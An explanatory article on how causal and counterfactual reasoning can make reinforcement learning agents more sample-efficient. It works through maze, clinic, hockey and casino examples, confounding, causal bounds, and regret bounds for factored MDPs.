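# Causal and counterfactual reasoning for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning agents

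## What lookup-table policies, causal models and sample efficiency are

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. This usually takes a lot of experience. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) thought it no coincidence that almost all the successes of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, had come in simulators, where experience is easy to collect.

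Causal reasoning is one proposed way to reduce the experience an agent needs. An agent that has learned how its actions bring about outcomes may be able to work out what to do in a situation it has rarely met, whereas an agent that has only recorded which actions led to reward in each situation has to learn there from scratch. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods based on this idea and defines them by their use of additional assumptions or prior knowledge about the mechanisms linking actions to consequences. The savings in experience therefore depend on assumptions that may be false.

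### States, policies and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for selecting an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, and the value of a state under a policy is the average return the policy earns from that state.

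*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a widely used textbook, contains an example small enough to solve by hand. A rat enters a maze at junction S1, where a left turn leads to junction S2 and a right turn to junction S3. At either of these, the rat turns once more and reaches a box of food, which ends the run. The boxes beyond S2 hold rewards of 0 (left) and 4 (right), and those beyond S3 hold 2 (left) and 3 (right). Discounting does not affect the argument, so we use γ = 1.

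Write Q(s, a) for the best return still available after taking action a in state s. These numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available there. In the maze, we calculate these values backwards from the food. The best turn at S2 is worth 4 and the best turn at S3 is worth 3, so turning left at S1 is worth 4 and turning right is worth 3. The optimal policy is therefore to turn left at S1 and then right at S2.

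Regret is the total reward a learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. Suppose a rat tries four boxes once each, finding rewards of 0, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and from then on always returns to the last one. Its regret is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A slower rat that needs two visits to each box before it settles has a regret of 14. Both end up with the same policy, so their final behaviour doesn't show this difference. Sample efficiency captures the difference because it measures how much reward a learner attains for a given amount of interaction with its environment, including while it is learning. Computation doesn't count as interaction, so a method that computes for an hour between steps can be very sample-efficient.

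### Learning with and without a model

A model-free learner estimates values, or a policy, directly from experience. Q-learning, the textbook case, keeps one number for each pair of state and action and adjusts it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and α sets the size of the adjustment. If every entry starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the rat turns left and then right on its first run, the entry for turning right at S2 rises to 2. The entry for turning left at S1 stays at zero, because every entry at S2 was still zero when the rat made that turn. It rises to 1 on the second run. The food's effect on the entries moves back only one junction per run, so learning is very slow in a long maze.

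A model-based learner also learns to predict the next state and reward, or has such a predictor from the start, and then plans with it. Sutton and Barto use "planning" for any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. After each real step, their Dyna-Q algorithm records what followed, then randomly picks several remembered state–action pairs, looks up their recorded results, and applies the Q-learning adjustment as if they had just happened. They tested it in a 47-state maze and averaged the results over 30 repetitions. Without planning, the agent took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With five simulated steps per real step it took about five episodes, and with fifty it took three.

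All the agents in that comparison had the same kind of experience, but the planning agents extracted more from it. However, the maze was deterministic, so one visit was enough to record a transition correctly. Sutton and Barto point out that the non-planning agent looks especially poor because it passes information back only one step at a time. Model-free methods that look several steps back would do better.

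Dyna-Q's model is itself a table, with no entries for state–action pairs the agent has never tried. Its gain therefore comes from reusing old experience rather than from generalisation. Having a model is a separate advantage from having knowledge that carries over to new situations.

### Two meanings of "lookup table"

"Lookup table" can describe a way of learning in which the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, or for each state and action, and learns nothing directly about one entry from experience of another. Such an agent needs a lot of experience when there are many states. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,576 states, and the agent must fill in the entry for each state it may need, even if 19 of the variables make no difference to the right action.

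The phrase "lookup-table policy" can also describe a way of storing a finished policy, as a list that gives one action for each state. The same list could come from an agent that learned by trial and error or from an engineer who computed it with a perfect causal model, so a reader can't tell from the list which method produced it.

The storage sense matters because every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary, a standard result that van Seijen and colleagues recall. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so if the number of states is finite, a table can store it. In a fixed, finite, fully observed MDP, an agent with a causal model, however accurate, therefore cannot earn a higher expected return than the best table. The model can at most help the agent reach an equally good policy sooner.

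Each condition in that sentence matters. If the environment changes, the old table may be wrong, and an agent that understands the mechanism may be able to repair it without starting over. If the agent does not observe everything relevant, a table based on what it does observe may work poorly. For example, if the experimenter swaps the contents of the boxes each day and marks the day with a smell at the entrance, a table that lists only junctions cannot do well on both kinds of day because it leaves out the smell. Listing junctions together with smells fixes this, so the tabular format is not the cause of the failure. A table can also be possible in principle but far too large to store or fill.

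An agent does not need a causal model to act optimally in a known, unchanging MDP, but it may need one to learn quickly. Claims that an agent needs a causal model therefore have to specify what it needs the model for. How many samples the model saves depends on the structure of the environment and on what the agent is entitled to assume about it.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model describes how each quantity in a system gets its value. It has variables of interest, noise variables that stand for everything outside the model, and a probability distribution over the noise. It also has one equation for each variable of interest, which computes the variable from its direct causes and its noise. These equations define a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

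Deng and colleagues illustrate this with scurvy. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, and vitamin C prevents the disease. Fruit does not appear in the equation for scurvy, because it acts only through the vitamin. If a ship changes its provisions, sailors may eat more or less fruit, but the fruit's vitamin content and the body's response to the vitamin stay the same. A learner that represents these three parts separately has to update only the first, whereas one with a single table over all combinations of fruit, vitamin and illness cannot record that the other two have not changed.

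An intervention, written do(A = a), sets a variable from outside. In the model, it replaces the variable's own equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting a variable to a value can have quite different implications from seeing it take that value. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small clinic example.

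In the model, U is a patient's age, rescaled so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 1 to everyone with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to older patients. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if U is below 0.4. Under treatment 1, the threshold is lower by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and treatment 0 is better because it cures everyone treatment 1 cures as well as patients with U between 0.3 and 0.4.

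If the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% of patients would recover, against 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1. Treatment 1 nevertheless looks better in the clinic's records. Every patient on treatment 0 has U of at least 0.8, so none of them recovers, while the recovery rate among patients on treatment 1 is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

Age is a confounder here: a common cause of the action and the outcome which the learner, looking only at treatments and recoveries, does not observe. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, put the general case in two lines:

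Seeing the action: E[R | s, a] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

Setting the action: E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

Both lines average the same rewards over the hidden factor u, and only the weights differ. We learn something about u when we see the action, because u helped to cause it, but not when we set the action ourselves.

### A counterfactual in three steps

A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. For example, a patient at the same clinic received treatment 1 and did not recover. Would treatment 0 have cured this patient? Calculating the answer from the equations takes three steps.

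1. Infer the noise from what happened. The patient received treatment 1, so U is below 0.8. The patient did not recover, so U is at least 0.3. Within those limits every value is equally likely.
2. Change the action. Delete the doctors' rule and set the treatment to 0, leaving the patient's age as it was.
3. Recompute the outcome. Under treatment 0 the patient recovers if U is below 0.4. The interval from 0.3 to 0.4 makes up 0.1 of a range of length 0.5, so the probability is 0.2.

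Unlike an ordinary forecast, a counterfactual keeps the noise, meaning the chance factors that contributed to the real outcome. Deng and colleagues picture this as two copies of the model side by side, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world. The copies share the same noise variables and differ only in the action.

With counterfactual reasoning, a learner can use a single experience to learn about actions it did not take. If an action failed, the learner may find from the inferred noise that every available action would have failed that time. In that case the failure was bad luck, and the learner has little reason to lower its estimate of the action's value.

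### The ladder of causal questions

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed structural causal models, arranged causal questions on a ladder of three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) divides the top rung in two. A what-if counterfactual is a question about what would have followed from another action, without using the actual outcome ("what if I had taken a shot instead of passing?"). A hindsight counterfactual uses that outcome ("I failed to score; what if I had taken a shot?"). In the clinic example, the questions on these four rungs all concern recovery under treatment 0, but each has a different answer.

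| Rung | Question | Probability of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do patients recover when their doctors have chosen treatment 0? | 0 |
| Intervention | How often would patients recover if everyone received treatment 0? | 0.40 |
| What-if counterfactual | Of patients who received treatment 1, how many would have recovered on treatment 0? | 0.50 |
| Hindsight counterfactual | Of patients who received treatment 1 and did not recover, how many would have recovered on treatment 0? | 0.20 |

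The what-if figure is higher than the interventional one because the patients who received treatment 1 are younger. The hindsight figure is lower because those patients have already failed to recover once, which suggests that they are older. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own actions can use ordinary conditional probabilities to answer every question except the hindsight one.

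Hindsight needs more because data from the lower rungs are not enough to answer questions about it. Imagine a machine with two buttons, each of which pays out on half of all presses. In one version, a hidden coin flip decides whether the machine pays that round, and both buttons give the same result. In another, the coin flip decides which of the two buttons pays. Pressing the buttons can never distinguish the two versions, because each round reveals the result of only one button. Yet after a losing press, the other button would certainly have lost in the first version and won in the second. Deng and colleagues cite a general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and others, which shows that the ability to answer questions on one rung almost never guarantees the ability to answer those on a higher one.

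The same gap exists in MDPs. One can always rewrite an MDP as a structural causal model, in which a fixed function computes the next state from the present state, the action and a noise term. Usually many such functions fit the same transition probabilities. They give the same predictions for the effect of every policy, but they can give different answers about what would have happened in a past episode if the agent had acted differently. A world model, meaning a learned predictor of the next state or observation from the present one and an action, can therefore be perfect for planning and still not determine these counterfactual answers. Any method that uses such answers needs further information, which usually comes from an assumption about how the noise enters the function.

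### A test for planning by consequences

Consequence-sensitive planning means choosing an action by internally predicting its outcomes, so that the choice changes when the prediction, or the value of the outcome, changes. Causal knowledge might make an agent learn faster without making it plan in this way, because the knowledge could help during training while the trained agent still acts from a fixed set of habits.

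That definition suggests a test, which we can illustrate with the rat maze. Suppose we train the rat until it reliably turns left and then right for the reward of 4. We then place it directly in that box, without running the maze, and it finds that the reward there is now 1. An agent that relies on stored values still assigns a value of 4 to the left turn at S1. Sutton and Barto stress that it must go back to the junctions and act, possibly many times, before its stored values change. An agent that plans combines its map with the new reward and turns right twice on its next run, for a return of 3. The test looks at this first run because the rat has not yet followed the old route to the smaller reward.

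Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran this test on real rats, in an experiment that Sutton and Barto describe. The rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and made one group sick with lithium chloride. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered food. The sickened rats pressed it much less from the start, although none of them had ever fallen ill after pressing it. Adams (1982) found that the effect depends on the amount of training. Devaluing the pellets sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but had little effect on rats that had made 500. Both groups had pressed energetically before the test. Sutton and Barto call it widely accepted that the less-trained rats were planning, though not all psychologists agree.

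van Seijen and colleagues built a version for artificial agents. Their grid world has a terminal at each end, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The agent first trains until its behaviour settles. The experimenters then lower the better reward from 4 to 1 and let the agent explore only the area around it, behind a one-way passage. Finally they start it in the middle and measure how much more training it needs before it heads for the terminal worth 2. They call this measure regret, but it counts training steps, weighted by the share of test runs that fail, and not lost reward. In thousands of steps:

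| Method | Learning the changed task from scratch | After training and a local change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (no model) | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(0.95) (no model, passes information back several steps) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Learned model, full planning | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Learned model, full planning, state space inflated fivefold with irrelevant detail | 32.98 | 0.00 |
| Learned model, one planning update per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |

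The model-based agent in the row with irrelevant detail learns slightly more slowly than Sarsa, which has no model, but it adapts immediately after the local change, while Sarsa does not. Sample efficiency on a single task is therefore weak evidence that an agent does or does not plan. The last row also shows that having a model is not enough if the agent makes little use of it.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) treats a score of zero on this test as a sign that a method adapts, but warns that the score is otherwise of little use for assessing model-based learning. Even an adaptive method may not score zero in a random environment, and details such as the starting positions and the time limit considerably affect the score.

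An agent's behavior also depends on when it plans. Sutton and Barto distinguish planning at decision time, which begins when the agent meets a state and ends when it chooses an action, from background planning, which improves stored values in advance. Dyna-Q plans in the background, and at the junction it only looks up the largest value in a table. Even so, it will take the new route on its first run after the reward changes if enough simulated steps have already updated the table, and the old route if they haven't.

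## When an agent's own experience is causal, and when data mislead

The clinic's records made the worse treatment look better because the doctors considered age when choosing treatments, but the learner could not see it. A learner that chose the treatments itself without knowing patients' ages would not have had this problem. Its choices could not depend on age, so the patients on each treatment would be similar in age. Schulte and Poupart argue more generally that an agent learning from its own actions can treat ordinary conditional probabilities as causal ones, so causal models have the most to offer agents that learn from someone else's data.

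### Why an agent's own actions are unconfounded

The argument involves a behavioural policy, which generates the data, and a learned policy, which is derived from those data. Schulte and Poupart call the two observation-equivalent if they choose actions based on the same observations, even if the actions they choose differ. For example, an agent meets this condition if it explores by acting at random one time in ten and otherwise follows its current best policy.

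The lemma behind the argument concerns an action A, any outcome Y, and a set of observed variables X that includes every direct cause of A:

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

This holds because the joint probability of the model's variables is a product with one factor per variable, each giving the probability of that variable given its direct causes. The intervention do(A = a) deletes the action's own factor. Once X fixes the causes of the action, this factor is the same in all the cases we are comparing, so it cancels out of the conditional probability anyway. The factor must be greater than zero, because we cannot estimate the effect of an action from data in which the behavioural policy never takes it.

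When an agent explores randomly, its actions depend partly on the output of a random number generator, which it may not record. This doesn't confound the data as long as that output affects nothing except the action. In a given state, the reward and next state then have the same distribution whether an action is observed or set by intervention, so the Q-values that the Bellman equation builds from them are also the same. The learner doesn't need to know the causal graph for this to hold.

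Schulte and Poupart sort the usual learning settings as follows.

| Setting | Observation-equivalent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Online, whether on-policy or off-policy | Yes | The learner runs the behavioural policy itself, even if it later reuses old data from a buffer |
| On-policy | Yes | The behavioural and learned policies are the same |
| Offline, everything observed | Yes | No cause of the recorded actions is hidden (AlphaGo's first training phase, on games by Go masters, is their example) |
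| Offline and off-policy, partly observed | Not in general | The recorded agent may have used information that the learner lacks |

Their example of the last row is a car that learns to drive from drone footage. The drivers in the footage braked when they saw the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show tail lights.

*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), a later version of the paper, restates the condition as whether the learner could execute the behavioural policy, meaning that the learner observes everything this policy used. Under this version, the learner can safely observe more than the agent that produced the data, and problems arise only if it observes less.

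An agent's own records can also be confounded if its choices depend on earlier observations but it stores only the latest observation with each action. The discarded history may have influenced both the action and the reward. Schulte and Poupart avoid this confounding by conditioning on the agent's beliefs, which summarise its history, as well as on its current observation.

The lemma implies that an online agent does not need a causal model to correct for confounding. It does not cover how much data the agent needs, and there are other reasons to use a causal model, such as leaving out irrelevant variables. The next section calculates how much data that saves.

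### A player's health, hidden from the coach

Schulte and Poupart's running example comes from a sport like ice hockey. The player is healthy, the player is close to the goal, and the goalie is healthy, each independently with probability 1/2. Players shoot if and only if they are healthy and close. A shot scores if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is not healthy.

A coach who studies match data sees positions, shots and goals, but not health. In the data, every player who shoots from close range is healthy, so these shots score whenever the goalie is unhealthy, which is half the time. If the coach then orders all players to shoot whenever they are close, half of them will be unhealthy and unable to score, so the success rate falls to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

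Schulte and Poupart's talk slides, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, illustrate this with a story about Rick Tocchet, coach of the Vancouver Canucks. He watches the Edmonton Oilers score on 50% of their close shots, tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close, and sees them score on 25%. He concludes that his players are worse than the Oilers, which doesn't follow.

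The error carries over into long-run values. For example, a team might follow a policy of shooting half the time when close to the goal. A shot ends the attack, and a team that holds back keeps its position half the time. If r is the chance that a shot scores, the value V of being close satisfies V = r/2 + V/4. The coach's figure of r = 1/2 gives V = 1/3, while the correct figure of r = 1/4 gives V = 1/6, so the coach's data make the policy look twice as good as it is.

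A what-if counterfactual gives the coach a third probability. If a player was close to the goal and did not shoot, the coach can ask whether the player would have scored by shooting. Healthy players always shoot from there, so this player must have been unhealthy and would have had no chance of scoring. The probability that a close shot scores is therefore 1/2 when the coach sees a player take one, 1/4 when the coach orders one, and 0 when the coach orders one from a player who had chosen not to shoot.

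For players who learn from their own shots, the three answers agree. A healthy player close to the goal has a 1/2 chance of scoring, whichever way we ask. The player already knew the state of their own health, so the decision to shoot or hold back reveals nothing more about it. In general, if X includes all the causes of the action apart from its private randomness, and none of its effects, then

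P(Y | X = x, A = a, do(A = a′)) = P(Y | X = x, do(A = a′)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a′)

The left-hand side is the what-if counterfactual, and the right-hand side is a frequency the agent can count, so what-if questions need no causal model in online learning.

Hindsight questions do need a causal model. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal doesn't shoot, and the team scores a moment later. The goal shows that the goalie is unhealthy, so a shot at the earlier moment would certainly have gone in. Without hindsight, the chance was 1/2. The player had observed every cause of the action but not every cause of the reward, and the later goal revealed the missing one, the goalie's health. To use that information to judge the earlier shot, the player needs the equation for scoring and has to assume that the goalie's health has not changed. According to the slides, hindsight has no obvious use when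 the agent is choosing an action, because the outcome isn't known yet. Its main use is in training, which a later section covers.

### A casino that exploits its players' habits

The argument for online learning assumes that the agent knows what its choices depend on. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, studied a learner that lacks this knowledge. A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent repeats one decision and the state doesn't change. The paper's example is a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2.

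The casino has noticed that players choose machines by habit, depending on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Each condition is true half the time. A sober player chooses M1 when the machines are not blinking and M2 when they are, and a drunk player does the opposite. Players are unaware that either condition influences their choice. The machines sense both conditions and adjust their chances of paying out one unit. Asterisks mark the machine the player would naturally choose.

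| Machine played | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

All four columns are equally likely. Players who follow their habits win with probability 0.10 or 0.20, which averages to 0.15. An inspector who assigns players to machines at random finds that M1 pays out with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, and that M2 does too. If the law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, the casino passes the inspection even though its customers win only 15% of the time.

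A standard bandit algorithm, like the inspector, chooses machines without regard to the player's habit. Thompson sampling, for example, keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the larger draw. It earns 0.30 per round, and more data won't help because the two machines' average payouts are equal.

A learner can do better by first noting which machine it was about to play. When its habit is to play M1, the payout rates are those in the first or last column, where M1 pays 0.10 or 0.20 and M2 pays 0.50 or 0.40. The other two columns work the same way with the machines swapped.

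| | Then plays M1 | Then plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Was about to play M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Was about to play M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The learner should always do the opposite of what it intended, which earns an average of 0.45 per round. No policy could earn more, even with full knowledge of the drink and the lights, because the unintended machine is better in every column. Thompson sampling earns 0.15 less per round, or 1,500 units less over 10,000 rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes Thompson sampling's regret as linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

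Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's rule for such problems, the regret decision criterion, is to choose the action a with the largest E[Y_a | X = x], where X is the action the agent intends, x is its value in the current round, and Y_a is the reward that a would bring. This expectation is a what-if counterfactual because it concerns the reward from one action in rounds where the agent was inclined towards another.

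### What the causal analysis adds to a table

The winning policy in the casino is a lookup table with four entries, so its gain doesn't show that counterfactual reasoning beats lookup tables. An ordinary learner could fill in the table by treating the intended machine as part of the state and counting payouts. The standard learner loses because it leaves the intended machine out of its table. Schulte and Poupart's lemma explains why counting payouts works. Once the learner records its intention and chooses on that basis, its final action depends only on the intention and its own random draws. The counterfactual mean E[Y_a | X = x] then equals the average payout over rounds in which the learner intended x and played a.

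The algorithm in the 2015 paper, causal Thompson sampling, is close to such a table. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it keeps one distribution for each pair of intended and actual action. It uses observational records to fill in the entries where the two agree, because a habitual player who chose M1 also intended M1. It starts with no information about the other entries and learns them by playing.

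Causal analysis first gives a reason to record the player's intention. Randomising the choice, the usual remedy for confounding, gives correct averages but discards the intention, which is the player's only evidence of the hidden variables.

It can also save samples by combining data sets. Suppose we have records of habitual play, with a payout of 0.15 on M1, and results from a randomised trial, with a payout of 0.30 on M1. Neither contains an entry for people who intended M2 and played M1, because the trial did not ask about intentions. However, half of the people assigned to M1 in the trial would have chosen it anyway, so

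0.30 = 1/2 × 0.15 + 1/2 × E[Y_M1 | X = M2]

The missing entry is 0.45. If the habits and machines were the same in both data sets, the learner can work out that it should go against its habit before ever doing so. According to the survey, the 2015 algorithm did not use an identity of this kind to initialise its missing entries. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) is about combining observational and experimental data. The subtraction above is enough only when there are two actions. With ten, each action's trial average gives one equation with nine unknowns.

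Recording intentions can also waste data. With ten actions, the learner must estimate 100 entries instead of 10, one for each pair of intended and chosen actions. If the intention carries no information about the reward, spreading experience over the extra entries brings no benefit.

Schulte and Poupart doubt that the problem arises for artificial agents. A person may be unaware of what drives an intention, but a program's interface defines its possible inputs, and so the causes of its outputs. A learner with access to the program could condition on those inputs. This objection is convincing for a single program learning from its own choices, but weaker when the learner advises a human, whose hunches may reflect things the learner can't see, or receives recommendations from another system without that system's inputs. Bareinboim and colleagues, in their introduction to the field, recommend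 policies that take intentions into account when agents have their own biases and act in adversarial environments, as in the casino example.

### Starting from confounded records

Many agents could begin with a large set of records from someone else's decisions and then learn online. Taking the records at face value can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 records, which an agent counts as its own experience. Of these, 8,000 are for treatment 1, with 3,000 recoveries, and 2,000 are for treatment 0, with none. Treatment 0 would cure 40% of all patients and treatment 1 only 30%, but the agent would have to give treatment 0 to 6,000 patients before that treatment's average recovery rate in its data reached even 30%. An agent that favours whichever treatment looks better would take far longer to reach that point, because it would mostly give treatment 1.

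One remedy is adjustment. If the match data included the players' health, the coach could average over it:

P(score | close, do(shoot)) = Σ P(health) P(score | health, close, shoot) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4

This corrects the bias, so an agent could start online learning with the adjusted estimate as if it had run the trials itself. Schulte and Poupart describe work by Wang and others (2021) that puts such adjusted probabilities into the Bellman equation, given a causal model of the whole state. They also question how useful this is, since an offline learner usually lacks the variable that the formula needs. It would make sense where the records include variables the agent won't later see, such as laboratory results in hospital files that a bedside device won't have. The sports example has a further difficulty because unhealthy players never shoot, so no amount of match data can supply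 the zero in the second term, which comes from knowing the rules of the example.

When the confounder is missing from the records, the learner can still use them to limit what the answer could be. Let p_a be the share of recorded rounds in which action a was taken and r_a the average reward in those rounds, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Then

E[Y | do(a)] = p_a r_a + (1 − p_a) q_a

where q_a is the average reward that a would have earned in the rounds where the recorded agent did something else. The records say nothing about q_a, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The true average for a is therefore at least p_a r_a and at most p_a r_a + 1 − p_a. These limits are causal bounds. For the clinic, they place treatment 1 between 0.30 and 0.50 and treatment 0 between 0 and 0.80. Both intervals contain the true rates of 0.30 and 0.40, whereas the raw recovery rates of 0.375 and 0 are both wrong.

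An online learner can use the upper limits in a standard bandit method that plays whichever action might plausibly be best:

1. From the records, compute the ceiling h_a = p_a r_a + 1 − p_a for each action.
2. In online round t, compute m_a + √(2 ln t / n_a) for each action, where n_a is the number of times the learner has played a and m_a is its average reward from those plays. This is an optimistic estimate, and it is infinite for an action the learner has not tried.
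3. If the optimistic estimate exceeds h_a, replace it with h_a.
4. Play the action with the highest resulting score, and update its average with the new reward only.

Suppose online rounds are independent and come from the same population as the records, and the records are plentiful enough to make the ceilings exact. If an action's ceiling is below the best action's true average, the expected number of times the learner plays it is then less than one, however long the learner runs. Such an action can be chosen only if the optimistic estimate for the best action has fallen below the best action's true average. By a standard inequality, the probability of this in round t is less than 1/t³, and these probabilities add up to about 0.2 over all rounds from the second onwards. Without ceilings, the same method keeps trying inferior actions, and the number of these trials grows with the logarithm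 of the number of rounds. The usual logarithmic guarantee still holds for actions with higher ceilings, so valid bounds do not weaken it.

Suppose doctors gave treatment 1 to 80% of patients and 10% of those recovered. The ceiling on treatment 1's recovery rate is then 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28. If the other treatment would cure half of all patients, the learner will hardly ever try treatment 1. In the original clinic, the ceiling for treatment 1 is 0.50, above the best true rate of 0.40, so the guarantee does not imply any saving. The records do no harm there, and the learner first tries treatment 0, which has the higher ceiling and is in fact better.

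These bounds help most with actions that the recorded agent took often and with poor results. If the agent spread its choices evenly over ten actions, every interval is 0.9 wide. The bounds alone can't rule out an action before online learning begins, because no action's upper limit is below another's lower limit. An action's upper limit is at least 1 − p_a, which is at least the share of rounds given to any other action, and that share is at least the other action's lower limit. Ruling out an action this early requires a further assumption, for example about how strongly the hidden variable can affect the reward.

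Bareinboim and colleagues treat combining the two kinds of data as a separate task, called causal offline-to-online learning. The agent first uses offline data to pre-train representations of good policies, then refines its estimates through online experiments. They first develop a procedure for bandits that is robust to confounding, then extend it to sequences of decisions, including treatment plans that doctors revise as the patient responds.

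Schulte and Poupart outline one such extension, by Zhang and Bareinboim (2020). It estimates rewards and transitions from the offline data, then widens each estimate into an interval to allow for confounding. The agent then explores online, judging each policy by the highest value the intervals permit. Offline data narrow the intervals, so the agent has fewer promising but mistaken possibilities to test.

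Long sequences make this harder. Suppose the records contain only actions and a final reward between 0 and 1, and we want to evaluate a fixed plan of ten actions. If the recorded agent agreed with the plan 80% of the time at each step, independently, it followed the whole plan in about 11% of cases. In the other 89%, the plan's reward could have been anything from 0 to 1, so the interval for its average reward is 0.89 wide. Methods that get narrower intervals assume something about how the confounder behaves over time. Schulte and Poupart describe two opposite cases from this research: a "memoryless" confounder, which takes a fresh value at every step, and a "global" one, which stays the same throughout, like a player's health in their example.

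## How much experience causal structure saves in theory

An agent that learns from its own actions doesn't need a causal model to avoid confounding, so its main reason to use one is to learn from fewer samples. Theorists measure this saving with regret bounds. An upper bound is a guarantee for a particular algorithm, and a lower bound is a limit that no algorithm can beat. Below, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, and "of order" means ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

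### The cost of assuming nothing

*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) starts from the known result that any algorithm applicable to all MDPs has regret of order at least √(SAT) on some MDP.

We can see why by constructing a hard case. Suppose chance alone decides which of S situations the agent faces at each step. In each situation, one of the A actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others do so with probability 1/2. The agent doesn't know which action is better. It takes about 1/ε² trials to tell these two probabilities apart, so finding the better action in every situation takes about SA/ε² steps. If ε is about √(SA/T), T steps are not quite enough. The agent therefore misses the better action on a sizeable share of its steps and loses ε in expected reward each time, so its regret is of order εT = √(SAT).

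When the agent acts in episodes of H steps, the limit rises to √(HSAT). *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) uses hard cases in which only the first action of an episode affects its total reward. The agent gets only T/H informative trials, and each mistake lowers its reward for the whole episode. Known algorithms match this limit up to logarithmic factors.

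The same limit can be expressed as a number of episodes. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) credits Zhang and others with showing that an agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. In this version, the transition probabilities can differ between steps of an episode, so the agent has more to learn.

The limit applies to every algorithm, including one that reasons with causal models. In the hard case, the situations are unrelated, so experience in one doesn't help in the others. An agent can do better only if it can assume that some of its situations are related.

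### Factored MDPs

One such assumption is that the state consists of several variables, each depending on only a few others. In a factored MDP with m state variables, the transition probabilities are a product:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′₁ | x[Z₁]) × … × P_m(s′_m | x[Z_m])

x is the current state and action together, and x[Z_j] is the part of x that affects variable j. The set Z_j is the scope of variable j. The reward is a sum of parts that also have small scopes, and the agent observes each part separately.

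Osband and Van Roy give two algorithms for this setting. The first, posterior sampling, extends Thompson sampling from slot machines to whole MDPs. It starts from a probability distribution over possible MDPs, all of which have the known graph, and repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw one MDP at random from the current distribution.
2. Compute a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the drawn MDP.
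3. Follow this policy for the whole episode, recording rewards and state changes.
4. Update the distribution with the new data.

The agent explores because the draws vary most where it has the least data. If it has rarely tried an action, some draws will make the action look excellent, and the agent will try it. As the agent gathers data, the draws vary less and it explores less.

Osband and Van Roy state their cleanest bound for a symmetric case, where the expected regret is at most

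15 m τ √(J K T log(2mJT))

or of order τm√(JKT). The symbols are:

- m, the number of state variables
- τ, the number of steps in an episode (later papers write H)
- K, the number of values each variable can take
- ζ, the number of variables in each scope
- J = K^ζ, the number of combinations of values within a scope
- T, the total number of steps

The number of states, K^m, does not appear in the bound. The main terms come from counting observations. Each variable has its own table with J rows, and every step adds one observation to each of the m tables. After n observations of a row, the error in its estimated distribution over K values is about √(K/n). Summing these errors over T steps gives about √(JKT) for each variable. A wrong prediction can lose at most the reward left in the episode, which is no more than τ if each step's rewards add up to at most 1.

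This guarantee is an average over the MDPs in the starting distribution. The second algorithm, UCRL-Factored, instead plans with the most favourable MDP consistent with the data. Its bound has the same order and holds with high probability for any MDP with the given graph.

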